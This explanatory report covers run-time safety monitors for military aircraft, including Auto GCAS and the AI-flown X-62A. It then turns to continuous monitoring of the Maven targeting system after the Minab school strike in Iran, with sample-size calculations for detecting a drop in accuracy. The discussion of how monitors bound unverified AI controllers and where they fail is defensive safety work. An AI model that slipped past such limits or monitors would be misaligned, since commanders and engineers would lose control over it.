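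Auto GCAS finds the aircraft's position from GPS and inertial navigation, and looks up the ground ahead in stored terrain data. An engineer told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the software builds a profile of the highest points ahead, constantly recalculates the path a recovery would take, and starts the recovery if that path would hit the profile. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that none of this involves machine learning. Engineers can read and check the code for Auto GCAS, even though nobody can fully analyse the pilot.

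The same arrangement could make an AI pilot safer. Engineers would have to verify only the monitor, the backup manoeuvre and the switch, and Hobbs and colleagues note that a change to the controller would not require repeating this work. That would be a big advantage for software that developers retrain often. But the verification covers only the limits the monitor enforces. An AI pilot could stay above the ground and still perform badly in combat, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that a monitor does not remove the need for some confidence in the controller.

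### When to pull up

Suppose an F-16 is flying at 200 metres per second, about 450 miles per hour, with its nose 30 degrees below the horizon. In a 5 g pull-up, the wings produce lift equal to five times the aircraft's weight. Gravity cancels roughly one of the five, and the other four bend the flight path upwards in an arc of radius

*R* ≈ *v*² / (*g*(*n* − 1)) = 200² / (9.81 × 4) ≈ 1,020 m.

Here *v* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *n* is the lift as a multiple of the weight. The aircraft loses *R*(1 − cos 30°), or about 137 m, of height before it is level. The formula slightly overestimates the height loss, because gravity fully opposes the pull only in level flight. An exact calculation at constant speed gives 134 m.

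The aircraft may also have to roll upright before the pull begins, and it loses 200 × sin 30° = 100 m of height for each second of delay. With a one-second delay, the system has to act by about 240 m above the ground, plus a margin for errors in the terrain data and the aircraft's position.

| Dive angle at 200 m/s | Height lost in the pull-up | Height lost in a one-second delay | Total before any margin |
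|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 15 m | 35 m | 50 m |
| 30° | 137 m | 100 m | 237 m |
| 57° | 464 m | 168 m | 632 m |

The 57-degree dive resembles the April 2018 crash that killed a pilot of the Thunderbirds, the U.S. Air Force's display team. The Air Force investigation found that his F-16 hit the ground 57 degrees nose low after he had blacked out. Associated Press' *Air Force* (2018) reports that he was unconscious for about five seconds and that the aircraft crashed at about 450 miles per hour. At that speed and angle, an aircraft loses about 840 m of altitude in five seconds.

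Speed has an even larger effect than the table shows, because the radius grows with the square of the speed. In a 30-degree dive at 300 m/s, the total nearly doubles to 457 m.

### Why the system waits so long

Engineers could have made Auto GCAS act much earlier, but pilots can switch it off, and they would probably have left it off much of the time if it kept interrupting them. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) ranks avoiding collisions, the system's purpose, last of three design priorities, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot.

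To find out what pilots would accept, the developers had them fly towards terrain and recover when they felt they had to. The pilots also rated their anxiety at that moment, so that the developers could tell whether the pilots had pulled up earlier or later than intended. The "nuisance budget" is the time between the earliest recovery that would not be a nuisance and the last one that could still succeed. In the 30-degree dive, the pull-up must start no lower than 137 m. If the budget were 1.5 seconds (an invented figure), a pull-up that started above 287 m would annoy the pilot, which would leave only 150 m to allow for a slow roll or an inaccurate map.

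*Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy* reports tests of a related NASA system. The version tested prevented 98.5% of collisions in more than 60,000 simulated conditions. But when the researchers applied it to data from over 8,000 real flights, it activated unnecessarily in more than 30% of them, especially near airports, and few pilots would leave on a system that did this so often.

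Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, who said they trusted Auto GCAS mainly because of its lack of false alarms. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) found that operational pilots also generally welcomed the system, while keeping a healthy scepticism about it. The evidence from operational squadrons consists of pilots' opinions rather than a count of nuisance activations.

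The same field study concluded that a cue on the pilot's display could change how pilots fly. The cue is a pair of arrows that move toward each other as an automatic recovery approaches. Lyons and colleagues had raised the same concern, that pilots might use the arrows to fly closer to the ground. If many did so, the system would lose some of its safety benefit.

### Safe sets

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not yet broken the rule "do not hit the wall", but no driver or computer can prevent the crash. Engineers therefore distinguish the *constraint set*, the states in which the system has not yet broken the rule, from the smaller *safe set*, the states from which it can still avoid ever breaking it.

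For the diving aircraft, let *m* be the height it has minus the height it needs for a recovery, including the delay and the margin. The safe set contains every combination of height, speed and attitude for which *m* is zero or more. An aircraft that starts inside the set will stay inside it as long as

d*m*/d*t* ≥ 0 whenever *m* = 0.

Once the aircraft has no height to spare, the command to its controls must keep the height it has from dropping below the height it needs. The pull-up does this because, although the aircraft keeps descending at first, the dive becomes shallower, so the height it needs falls at least as fast as the height it has. As long as there is height to spare (*m* is positive), the monitor can let the pilot do anything.

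This reasoning applies whether the pilot is a student, an expert or a neural network. However, it assumes that the aircraft behaves like the engineers' model and that the sensors measure its position correctly. If the real aircraft rolls more slowly than the model predicts, the true safe set is smaller than the one the computer uses.

### The F-16 system's record

Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, said in December 2026 that Auto GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). That is about one aircraft a year over twelve years. Both figures exceed a forecast cited in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025), which was 11 aircraft and nine pilots over the F-16's remaining life. Israel is now buying the system for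 its F-16s.

Lockheed Martin developed Auto GCAS with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA, so the company's count of saves is not independent. Counting a save also requires judging that the pilot would otherwise have crashed. That is easy to accept for an unconscious student in a steep dive, but less certain for a distracted pilot who might have looked up in time.

Before the system entered service, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, which oversees the Air Force's fighter units. If the trials were independent and resembled real emergencies, the failure rate was below about 0.18% at 95% confidence, by the 3/*n* rule for trials without failures. The trials probably did not fully resemble real emergencies, because test pilots set up the dives deliberately and presumably checked the sensors first.

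The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to flights into the ground and estimates that the collision avoidance system can prevent 98% of them. Twelve saves are not enough to confirm that figure. Even if the system works in 98% of emergencies, there is a 23% chance of at least one failure in 13 emergencies. To check the estimate, analysts would need to know how many aircraft crashed while the system was installed, switched on and receiving good data.

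Before Auto GCAS was in wide use, Edwards Air Force Base quoted one of its test pilots as expecting such crashes to fall "to nearly zero". F-16 pilots have continued to die in them. Besides the Thunderbirds pilot, one died in Michigan in December 2020 when he became disoriented at night while wearing night-vision goggles. The U.S. Air Force (2021) found that a degraded GPS tracking system had substantially contributed to his death. Neither crash is evidence against Auto GCAS unless it was working at the time, but it also relies on GPS, so a single failure could both confuse a pilot and weaken the system that is supposed to rescue them.

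Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024) reports that an F-16's combined GPS and inertial navigation unit and its backup both failed in bad weather before a 2023 crash off South Korea. The pilot ejected safely. Without reliable position data, an automatic safety monitor can either act on bad data or stand down. A design that puts "do no harm" first would favour standing down, and the pilot would then need a clear warning that the protection is gone.

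A monitor protects only against the hazard it measures, and other accidents involve hazards that Auto GCAS does not measure. In June 2016, two F-16s collided head-on over Georgia, according to the U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Accident Investigation Board Report*. Both pilots survived. Developers have built a separate system to prevent mid-air collisions. *F-16 Crashes in Northern Michigan, Pilot in Stable Condition After Ejecting* (Greet, 2026) reports that radio traffic pointed to a possible bird strike in the September 2026 crash of an F-16 in Michigan.

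### Compared with a minimum altitude

Air forces also use rules, such as a minimum altitude for training flights, to keep pilots away from the ground. An alert pilot who follows these rules will rarely need Auto GCAS. But the system is meant to save pilots who have fainted, become disoriented or fixed their attention on something else, and who therefore cannot follow the rules. Earlier systems that only sounded a warning had the same weakness, because the pilot had to recognise the warning and respond correctly.

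A fixed minimum altitude also cannot suit every manoeuvre. A floor of 632 m would leave pilots enough height to recover from the 57-degree dive, but they could not practise low flying. Lowering the floor to 50 m would permit low flying but would be far too low for a steep dive. The monitor can adjust the limit to each aircraft's speed and angle many times during a single manoeuvre, which no written rule can do.

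The rule still has some advantages. It costs almost nothing, works without GPS, and leaves room for obstacles missing from the terrain data. It also applies to every aircraft immediately, whereas Auto GCAS took nearly three decades to develop and could not be added to earlier F-16s through a software update because their flight computers were analogue. A sensible air force would have both, along with a rule about when pilots may switch the monitor off.

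### Letting AI fly the X-62A

The X-62A shows what a monitor can do when nobody fully understands the software controlling the aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that developers in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, trained AI agents through what the programme manager called "billions" of simulations. The agents began flying the X-62A in late 2022, and in September 2023 one fought a mock dogfight against an F-16 flown by a human.

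The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software. At nearly 5,000 lines per flight, there were far too many changes for the months of checking such code normally gets. The team instead relied on several protections. The agents flew defensive manoeuvres before offensive ones, and human pilots were aboard to take over. The aircraft also has automatic "safety trips", which end the experimental control when the aircraft reaches preset limits.

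Gray, one of the safety pilots, told The Air Current that the team had left the trips unchanged because it was handing the aircraft to "completely unproven robots". In his view, each test was therefore no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the trips also let developers change an agent after a flight and fly the new version within hours.

FlightGlobal reports that the safety pilots never had to intervene in the dogfight trials. This is encouraging, but the report omits how often the automatic trips cut in. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other in nose-to-nose passes. If each was flying at 200 m/s, they were about a second and a half from colliding, which gives a human very little time to notice a mistake and take over.

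In April 2026, AI flew 27 intercepts of a T-38 training jet in eight X-62A flights, according to AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. The AI reacted to live data from an infrared sensor, whereas earlier tests used simulated data. A separate programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested improved safety rules with an agent from another company, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. If the same safety rules work with any company's agent, the Air Force could change suppliers without rebuilding its protections.

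### A fence in the air

Auto GCAS takes over completely for a few seconds. Another experiment with the X-62A used a gentler method to enforce several limits at once. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 tests in five flights in September 2024. A human pilot flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break the limits. In some tests, the system had to keep the aircraft on one side of a *geofence*, a virtual boundary. In one altitude test, it enforced a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet.

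The software mixes the pilot's command with the command for a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees:

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command.

When the aircraft is far from a limit, *λ* is close to zero and the pilot has full control. *λ* rises smoothly towards one as the aircraft nears the edge of the safe set. In one test, the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to roll the aircraft through the geofence, but the software kept it flying alongside the boundary.

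The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and behind the geofence in every test. It exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than in the simplified model. It also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and in some tests it lost speed rapidly. Fourteen successes in a row would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 19%, so the case for the system depends largely on the mathematics and on how well the model matches the aircraft.

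This work matters for the uncrewed combat aircraft that the US Air Force is developing to fly with its fighters. General Atomics first flew its prototype in August 2025, and Anduril followed in October. Unlike the X-62A, which always carries a safety pilot, these aircraft have nobody aboard to take over, and an enemy may jam their link to the ground. Automatic limits may then be the only protection left. However, engineers have more backup manoeuvres to choose from, because they can let an uncrewed aircraft crash in an empty field.

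### From aircraft to targets

A run-time monitor works only if sensors can measure the hazard and there is a safe fallback. Collision with the ground meets both conditions. Sensors can measure height, speed and terrain, physics can be used to predict the aircraft's path well over the next few seconds, and climbing is nearly always safe.

The rule "Do not strike a civilian" fails the first condition because no sensor measures whether someone is a civilian, which can depend on what the person is doing and why. A monitor would have to make the same difficult identification as the targeting software, so it would no longer be simple enough for engineers to check its code. Developers could add a second recognition model and have the system hold fire when the two disagreed. That might catch some mistakes, but two models trained on similar images could easily make the same mistake, as the two Patriot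 batteries did with the F/A-18.

Holding fire is usually a safe fallback for a drone that attacks vehicles, but not for a Patriot battery when a real missile is coming towards it. A weapon already in flight cannot simply stop, although engineers could design it to divert to an empty area.

Limits on where and when a weapon may attack are much easier to enforce. A geofence and a clock can technically enforce Directive 3000.09's requirement to stay within the commander's intended area and time. The clock is more dependable, because a drone without GPS can still keep time but may be unable to determine its position.

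Limits on target type work in some cases. A drone that attacks only radars can measure the frequency and pattern of a signal, and ignore anything that doesn't match. A limit such as "armoured vehicles only" depends on the recognition software, so it fails whenever that software mistakes a truck for a tank. People also need to compare the software's results over time, because a monitor that checks each shot cannot detect whether the software has been getting worse for weeks.

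Area and time limits reduce the number of chances to make a mistake without changing the error rate. Suppose a drone searches 100 square kilometres for four hours and sees 400 civilian vehicles. If its software mistakes 1% of them for military vehicles, it will make four mistakes on average. If its commander confines it to 25 square kilometres for two hours, and civilian traffic is evenly spread, it will see 50 civilian vehicles and average half a mistake. The commander still has to find out who is in the smaller area, because a geofence drawn around a busy town would leave most of the civilian vehicles inside it.

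## Project Maven in the 2026 Iran campaign: monitoring a targeting system in use

Automatic limits cannot detect a gradual decline in a targeting system's performance, so an armed force also has to compare the system's results over many uses. Engineers call this continuous monitoring. It is needed most for software that helps choose many targets quickly. The leading American example is the Maven Smart System, which the US military used in early 2026 to plan strikes on thousands of targets in Iran.

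### What Maven does

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to have software search drone video, because drones recorded far more than analysts could watch. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main contractor. The Maven Smart System grew out of that project. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the system combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. In 2024, the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

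Image-recognition models put a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst can confirm or correct the label, compare the aircraft and weapons within reach, order a strike and watch the result, all in the same program. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the exercise figure compares staff numbers and doesn't measure mistakes.

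Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Developers have since had more than two years to improve the models, so these figures are a poor guide to how Maven performed in Iran.

Maven's users can also put questions to a language model through Palantir's software. Until now this has been Anthropic's Claude. It summarises documents, looks for patterns in thousands of detections and helps draft possible courses of action. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that all US combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American military operations, use Maven, and that the Pentagon is extending it to logistics and budgets.

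### The figures from Operation Epic Fury

The American air campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. Most accounts repeat the figures of about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Both are close to what officials originally reported, but later writers have changed what each figure refers to.

The first figure comes from a Washington Post article. The passage reproduced in OODA Loop's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to U.S. campaign in Iran* reports that the military used Maven to strike 1,000 targets. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites the same article but states that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets. The reproduced passage does not support this much stronger claim about the software.

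The second figure, "13,000 targets in 38 days", comes from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, quoted in Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (2026). The article calls these airstrikes, but targets and strikes are different, because one target may take several missiles. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* gives Central Command's count as more than 13,000 targets by 9 April, which is consistent with Stanley's figure. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, says the total reached 13,000 after one month, which is probably a looser way of dating it.

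American forces used Maven to help plan the campaign, in which they struck about 1,000 targets on the first day and about 13,000 in 38 days, an average of 342 a day. Officials did not say how many of those targets Maven had found or recommended, or how many involved Claude. Planners had prepared many of the targets in advance, so the first day's pace of one target every 86 seconds doesn't show how quickly they chose each one.

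### The school in Minab

According to a UN fact-finding mission, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, beside a Revolutionary Guard base, on the first day of the war. The mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, while Iranian state media put the toll at 182. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that an initial military inquiry found US forces likely responsible.

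Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon planned to withhold the full findings until after the November elections, and news coverage since then has not reported their release. Most of what is known about AI's part in the strike therefore comes from unnamed officials.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in March that the compound had probably been on a list of fixed targets that analysts had built up over decades. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance for the school, but the analysts either missed the change or failed to enter it in the database. The military mostly used AI for unknown or moving targets, not for sites already on the list.

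In October, Bloomberg's sources described a larger role for Maven. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which summarises the Bloomberg report, military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard site, and Maven then recommended attacking it on the first day. The sources also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site.

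Both accounts can be true if people left an outdated label in the records and software turned it into a recommendation. In that case the error came from people, but AI may have made it easier to miss. It is still unknown whether the recommendation changed anyone's decision, whether Claude processed anything about the school, or whether anyone asked for a software comparison of old and new images of the site, which might have revealed the walls. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision, but that is his assessment, not a finding of the inquiry.

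Senator Tim Kaine (2026) cited public reporting that an analyst had questioned the target as early as 2019. Zachary Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that the intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two of his sources said they did so for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's target-development platform. If these sources are right, basic monitoring detected the problem, but commanders could proceed without fixing it.

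### Monitoring step by step

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls comprehensive testing "no longer feasible" for many AI components. It therefore treats testing as a continuum that includes validating systems already in use.

A hypothetical headquarters uses an image-recognition model to find mobile missile launchers. The model marks 340 objects a day, and in tests 90% of its marks were correct.

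To monitor the system, the headquarters would first need to record the image, time, place, sensor, weather, model version and operator's decision for each mark. If the recommendation also relies on a database, the record should include the date someone last verified the entry. No check on image recognition would have caught the outdated label in Minab, because the fault was in the database.

Software can then compare each new image with those used in testing. Goodman, a researcher at a US Navy aviation laboratory, built a prototype for this with O'Shea and other colleagues. The prototype, described in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (2023), was intended eventually for tracking aircraft on carrier decks. It used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder rebuilds familiar kinds of image well and unfamiliar ones badly,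 so a large difference between the original and the copy is a warning that the image may be unfamiliar.

They tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. An autoencoder trained on digits tilted by up to 10 degrees reconstructed them less accurately as the tilt increased. A separate recognition model, trained on the same range of tilts, still identified every digit correctly at 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% at 90 to 120 degrees. An unfamiliar input is therefore a reason to check the model, but doesn't prove that it is wrong. A good decoy may also look entirely familiar and still fool the model. Digits are much simpler than battlefield images, so the experiment supports the principle more than the particular detector.

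Only people with better information can tell whether the marks are right. Each day, the headquarters would pick some marks at random and give the images to experts, who would judge them without seeing the model's answer and, where possible, use a second source. They should check the whole result as well as the box. Wallin (2025), of the Center for a New American Security, warns that technical measures of performance may not correspond directly to performance in operations. For example, a new model might draw more precise boxes without helping anyone choose better targets.

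Operators' rejections of marks provide a faster signal. If operators normally reject 6%, the headquarters would expect about 20 rejections a day. Forty in one day would be very unlikely by chance, and a supervisor could look into it that evening, long before the experts had finished. The cause might be fog, a new enemy tactic or a stricter shift leader. This signal fails if operators trust the software too much, as some reportedly did at Central Command.

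After each update, engineers should run the old and new versions on the same saved images. If the two versions give different answers on 100 of 2,000 images, experts need to judge only those 100 to find out which version is more accurate, since the others cannot affect the difference in accuracy. Engineers also need to include some recent images, or the comparison will miss whatever the enemy has changed since the old ones were taken.

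Finally, the headquarters has to decide beforehand which results would lead it to restrict or withdraw the model. It might require a second analyst to check every mark if accuracy seems to have fallen below 90%, and stop using the model if accuracy falls below 80%. Someone outside the targeting team should have the authority to enforce these limits. The Minab warnings illustrate the danger of an alert that a hurried commander can dismiss. A stricter system would block a target with an outdated record until someone verified it again or a named officer accepted the risk in writing.

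Withdrawing the model also has drawbacks. Analysts working alone would find fewer launchers, and some of those they missed might fire. Analysts also make mistakes, as the outdated label in Minab shows. The withdrawal threshold should therefore depend on how well the headquarters would do without the model, so the headquarters needs to measure its performance both with and without it.

### How many cases the experts must check

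Suppose the model's accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. The headquarters wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of noticing the fall if it is real. The standard formula for the number of cases is

*n* = [1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₀ − *p*₁)².

Here *p*₀ is the old accuracy and *p*₁ the new one. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With 0.90 and 0.85, the formula gives

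*n* = [1.645 × 0.300 + 0.842 × 0.357]² / 0.05² ≈ 252.

The experts could check 253 marks and raise the alarm if 34 or more were wrong. They would expect about 25 errors at the original accuracy and about 38 after the fall. Because errors come in whole numbers, this rule gives a false alarm slightly less than 5% of the time, and it detects the fall about 78% of the time.

The number of cases depends heavily on the size of the fall:

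| Accuracy falls from 90% to | Cases to check | Time needed at 20 checks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | about 1,470 | 74 days |
| 87% | about 670 | 34 days |
| 85% | about 250 | 13 days |
| 80% | about 70 | 4 days |

At 20 checks a day, noticing the fall to 85% would take 13 days, a third of a 38-day campaign. In that time the model would make about 220 more wrong marks than at its old accuracy, including any that operators caught. Noticing a fall to 88% would take longer than the campaign.

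The headquarters can detect a drop in accuracy with fewer checks by choosing which cases to check. Suppose a tenth of the images come from dusty days, and accuracy on those images drops from 90% to 60% while accuracy on the rest stays at 90%. Overall accuracy falls only to 87%, so a random sample would need about 670 cases to detect the change. If the experts check dusty images separately, 13 are enough. Four or more errors among the 13 would happen 3% of the time at the old accuracy and 83% of the time at the new one. This works only if somebody has guessed that dust might matter, but the 2024 figures on bad weather suggest that visibility would be a good guess.

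More frequent testing raises the chance of a false alarm. If the headquarters tests ten separate batches, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 40% even if the model has not changed. Officers who have seen several false alarms may ignore a real one. The headquarters could use a stricter threshold for each batch, but it would then need to check more cases. It could also respond to a first alarm by quickly checking more cases, and restrict the model only if the second sample confirms the result.

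### Why checked cases are scarce in war

The calculation assumes that experts can find out what each marked object really was, but the object may be hundreds of kilometres behind enemy lines, and a strike may have destroyed the evidence.

American forces study the results of strikes through battle damage assessment, which has three stages. Cohen explains that the first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. As with the strikes on men Lavender had wrongly marked, a hit on a misidentified target can be recorded as a success in the first two stages.

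In the Minab case, analysts finished the first two stages within a week, and the results indicated that the United States had hit the school. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike, but a US official told CNN that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. The sources also said that Central Command gave only a handful of officers access to what investigators had learned from interviews. Commanders who were still ordering strikes could have used that information to avoid repeating the mistake.

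Damage assessment can also be wrong. Suppose the experts misjudge one case in ten, regardless of whether the model was right. A true accuracy of 90% would then be measured as 82%, and 85% as 78%. The measured fall would be four points instead of five, and the number of cases needed to detect it would rise from about 250 to about 600. If the experts rely on the same outdated database as the targeting staff, they will repeat the system's mistakes, and reviewing more cases will not reveal them.

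Strikes are also an unrepresentative sample of the software's marks. Operators reject some bad marks before they lead to a strike, so the marks that remain are right more often than the software's full output. In the earlier example of a careful reviewer, software that was right 90% of the time led to approvals that were right 95.5% of the time. If the software deteriorated while the reviewers worked harder, the strike results might look unchanged. Launchers that the software never marked would be missing from the sample.

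Much of the checking therefore has to rely on evidence other than strikes. Experts can examine objects that the model marked but nobody attacked, using sharper images taken later from another angle. An armed force also knows where its own vehicles are, so it can run the model on images of them and get checked cases with little extra work. Those cases would show whether dust or a faulty sensor was affecting the model. However, a model may recognise American trucks well and still misidentify Iranian ones.

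### What changes with a language model

Much of a language model's output is harder to score than a mark on an image, which is either right or wrong. In Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026), Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, contrasts the image models of 2019, which might detect 20 people in a photo, with current models, which can also indicate that none of the people were there the day before and that they are standing next to a vehicle with a certain range, and recommend that a particular artillery unit strike them. An expert can check the number of people, but two experts may disagree about whether the artillery unit was the best choice.

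Reviewers can make the task more manageable by splitting an answer into separate claims and checking each one against the documents the model used. They can score the recommendation separately, using written criteria. They also need to look for omissions, since a summary can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out the one report that mentions a school.

Reviewers could not check every exchange with Maven. Breaking Defense reports that use of the system reached about 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in a day. At 500 tokens for each question and answer, that would be 40 million exchanges. The real number is probably much lower, because long documents use many tokens, but reviewers could still read only a tiny fraction. They would have to concentrate on the kinds of task that could contribute to a strike and keep separate figures for each. If there were ten kinds and each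 needed 250 checks, reviewers would have to make 2,500 checks in total.

Error rates can differ widely between tasks. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark published in 2025, on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. When asked about things that do not exist, models invented answers up to 94% of the time. Current models may do much better on such questions, but the wide spread is still a reason not to assume that a model that summarises well will also be reliable about weapon ranges.

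The headquarters also has a harder time defining what it is monitoring, because Palantir's tools let Maven's users build their own AI assistants and functions without writing code. Two staff officers may use the same model with different instructions and documents, and get answers of very different quality. For an investigator to be able to reproduce a bad answer, the record for each answer would need to include the model version, the instructions, the documents retrieved and the tool the officer had built.

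Frequent replacement leaves less time to learn how a model fails. If the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new models led it to replace one every month, a team doing 20 checks a day would need almost half of each model's service life to collect the 250 cases for a single task. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) expects some military AI models to change within hours. At that speed, monitoring a version in use could not provide enough evidence before the next one arrived, so more would have to come from automatic tests on saved cases. Under the paper's plan, such continuous methods would not be validated in realistic operational conditions until 2029 or 2030.

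The Pentagon may soon replace Claude. After Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the administration ordered agencies to move to other models within six months. CSIS describes both the order and a related court dispute. Maven's staff would then have to measure the replacement model on the same tasks before relying on it.

Commercial developers normally learn about faults from users' complaints and from studying how people use their models. On a classified network, the vendor may not be allowed to see the questions, the documents or the answers. Palantir or the military would then have to find the faults, even though the vendor understands the model best. Staff with security clearances could work for both sides, or the military could rewrite an example of the failure with invented places and send it to the vendor. Rewriting takes time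 and may remove the detail that caused the failure.

The 2025 guidebook is of little help here because it leaves the testing of generative AI to later editions. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon has gone from one AI vendor to eight on the most highly classified networks without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate them. Their point about workload is strong, since every additional model needs its own test results on every important task.

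### What is public about the monitoring of Maven

Officials have described several checks. Stanley said in May that his office was diligently testing its AI algorithms, and that he wanted people and machines to catch each other's mistakes. CSIS reports that analysts remain responsible for validating the labels Maven's image models produce. If the system stores the analysts' corrections, each one could serve as a checked case. Rechecking a sample of the labels they accepted would show how often they missed an error.

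The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and has produced image models for Maven, also accredits models. NGA (2024) announced a pilot scheme that examines how developers built and tested a model and how robust their methods are. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* describes a later campaign in which companies put their image models through a 90-day process. Such accreditation would reveal drift only if the agency repeated it with new images from the field.

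The Pentagon also measures how much people use Maven. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that classified use rose by 89% from one month to the next during the campaign. The same officials did not say what share of Maven's marks in Iran were wrong, how many had been checked by experts, or what result would lead them to restrict the system. They may have all of this in classified form, so their silence is not evidence that nobody monitors Maven. There are good reasons to keep some of it secret. For example, an enemy who knew that a model failed in dust would wait for dusty conditions.

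Outsiders have tried to judge the results from casualties instead. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence for advocates' claims that introducing Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A rise in deaths does not show that the software caused it, since the number of strikes, the kind of target and the rules on acceptable civilian harm all affect the toll. To separate those causes, an investigator would need to know what Maven had recommended, what the operator saw and what was actually at the target for a sample of strikes.

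## Military aviation accidents: what recording and investigation achieve

Long before they used AI, air forces kept the kind of record that outsiders lack for Maven. For decades, investigators of military aircraft accidents have studied what the aircraft did and what its crew saw, recommended changes, and counted the accidents that followed. Military aviation is therefore the longest test of whether an armed force learns from its failures. The rate of serious US military aviation accidents fell by about two thirds between 1975 and the mid-1990s, fell only slightly over the next two decades, and rose in the early 2020s.

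A flight data recorder stores measurements such as speed, altitude and the position of the controls, often several times a second. A voice recorder stores what the crew say and hear. A case that can survive impact, fire and water protects the memory. A recorder can show that a pilot pulled back on the stick but not why, so investigators also need wreckage, maintenance records and honest witnesses.

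### Why there are two investigations

After a serious crash, the American services usually hold two inquiries. A safety investigation board tries to find the cause quickly to prevent more deaths. An accident investigation board writes a separate report that the service typically publishes. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) complained to the Pentagon that neither the public nor Congress receives the safety boards' reports.

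The services separate safety investigations from discipline so that a mechanic who skipped a step can admit it. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI91-206(I)* (2004), a joint-service instruction, describes the safety investigation as "solely for the purpose of mishap prevention" and lets investigators promise witnesses confidentiality. According to Kirtland Air Force Base, home of the Air Force Safety Center, nobody may use the safety board's analysis or witnesses' confidential statements to discipline anyone. Under this protection, called the *safety privilege*, a commander can still punish a pilot who broke the rules, but has to establish the facts from other evidence.

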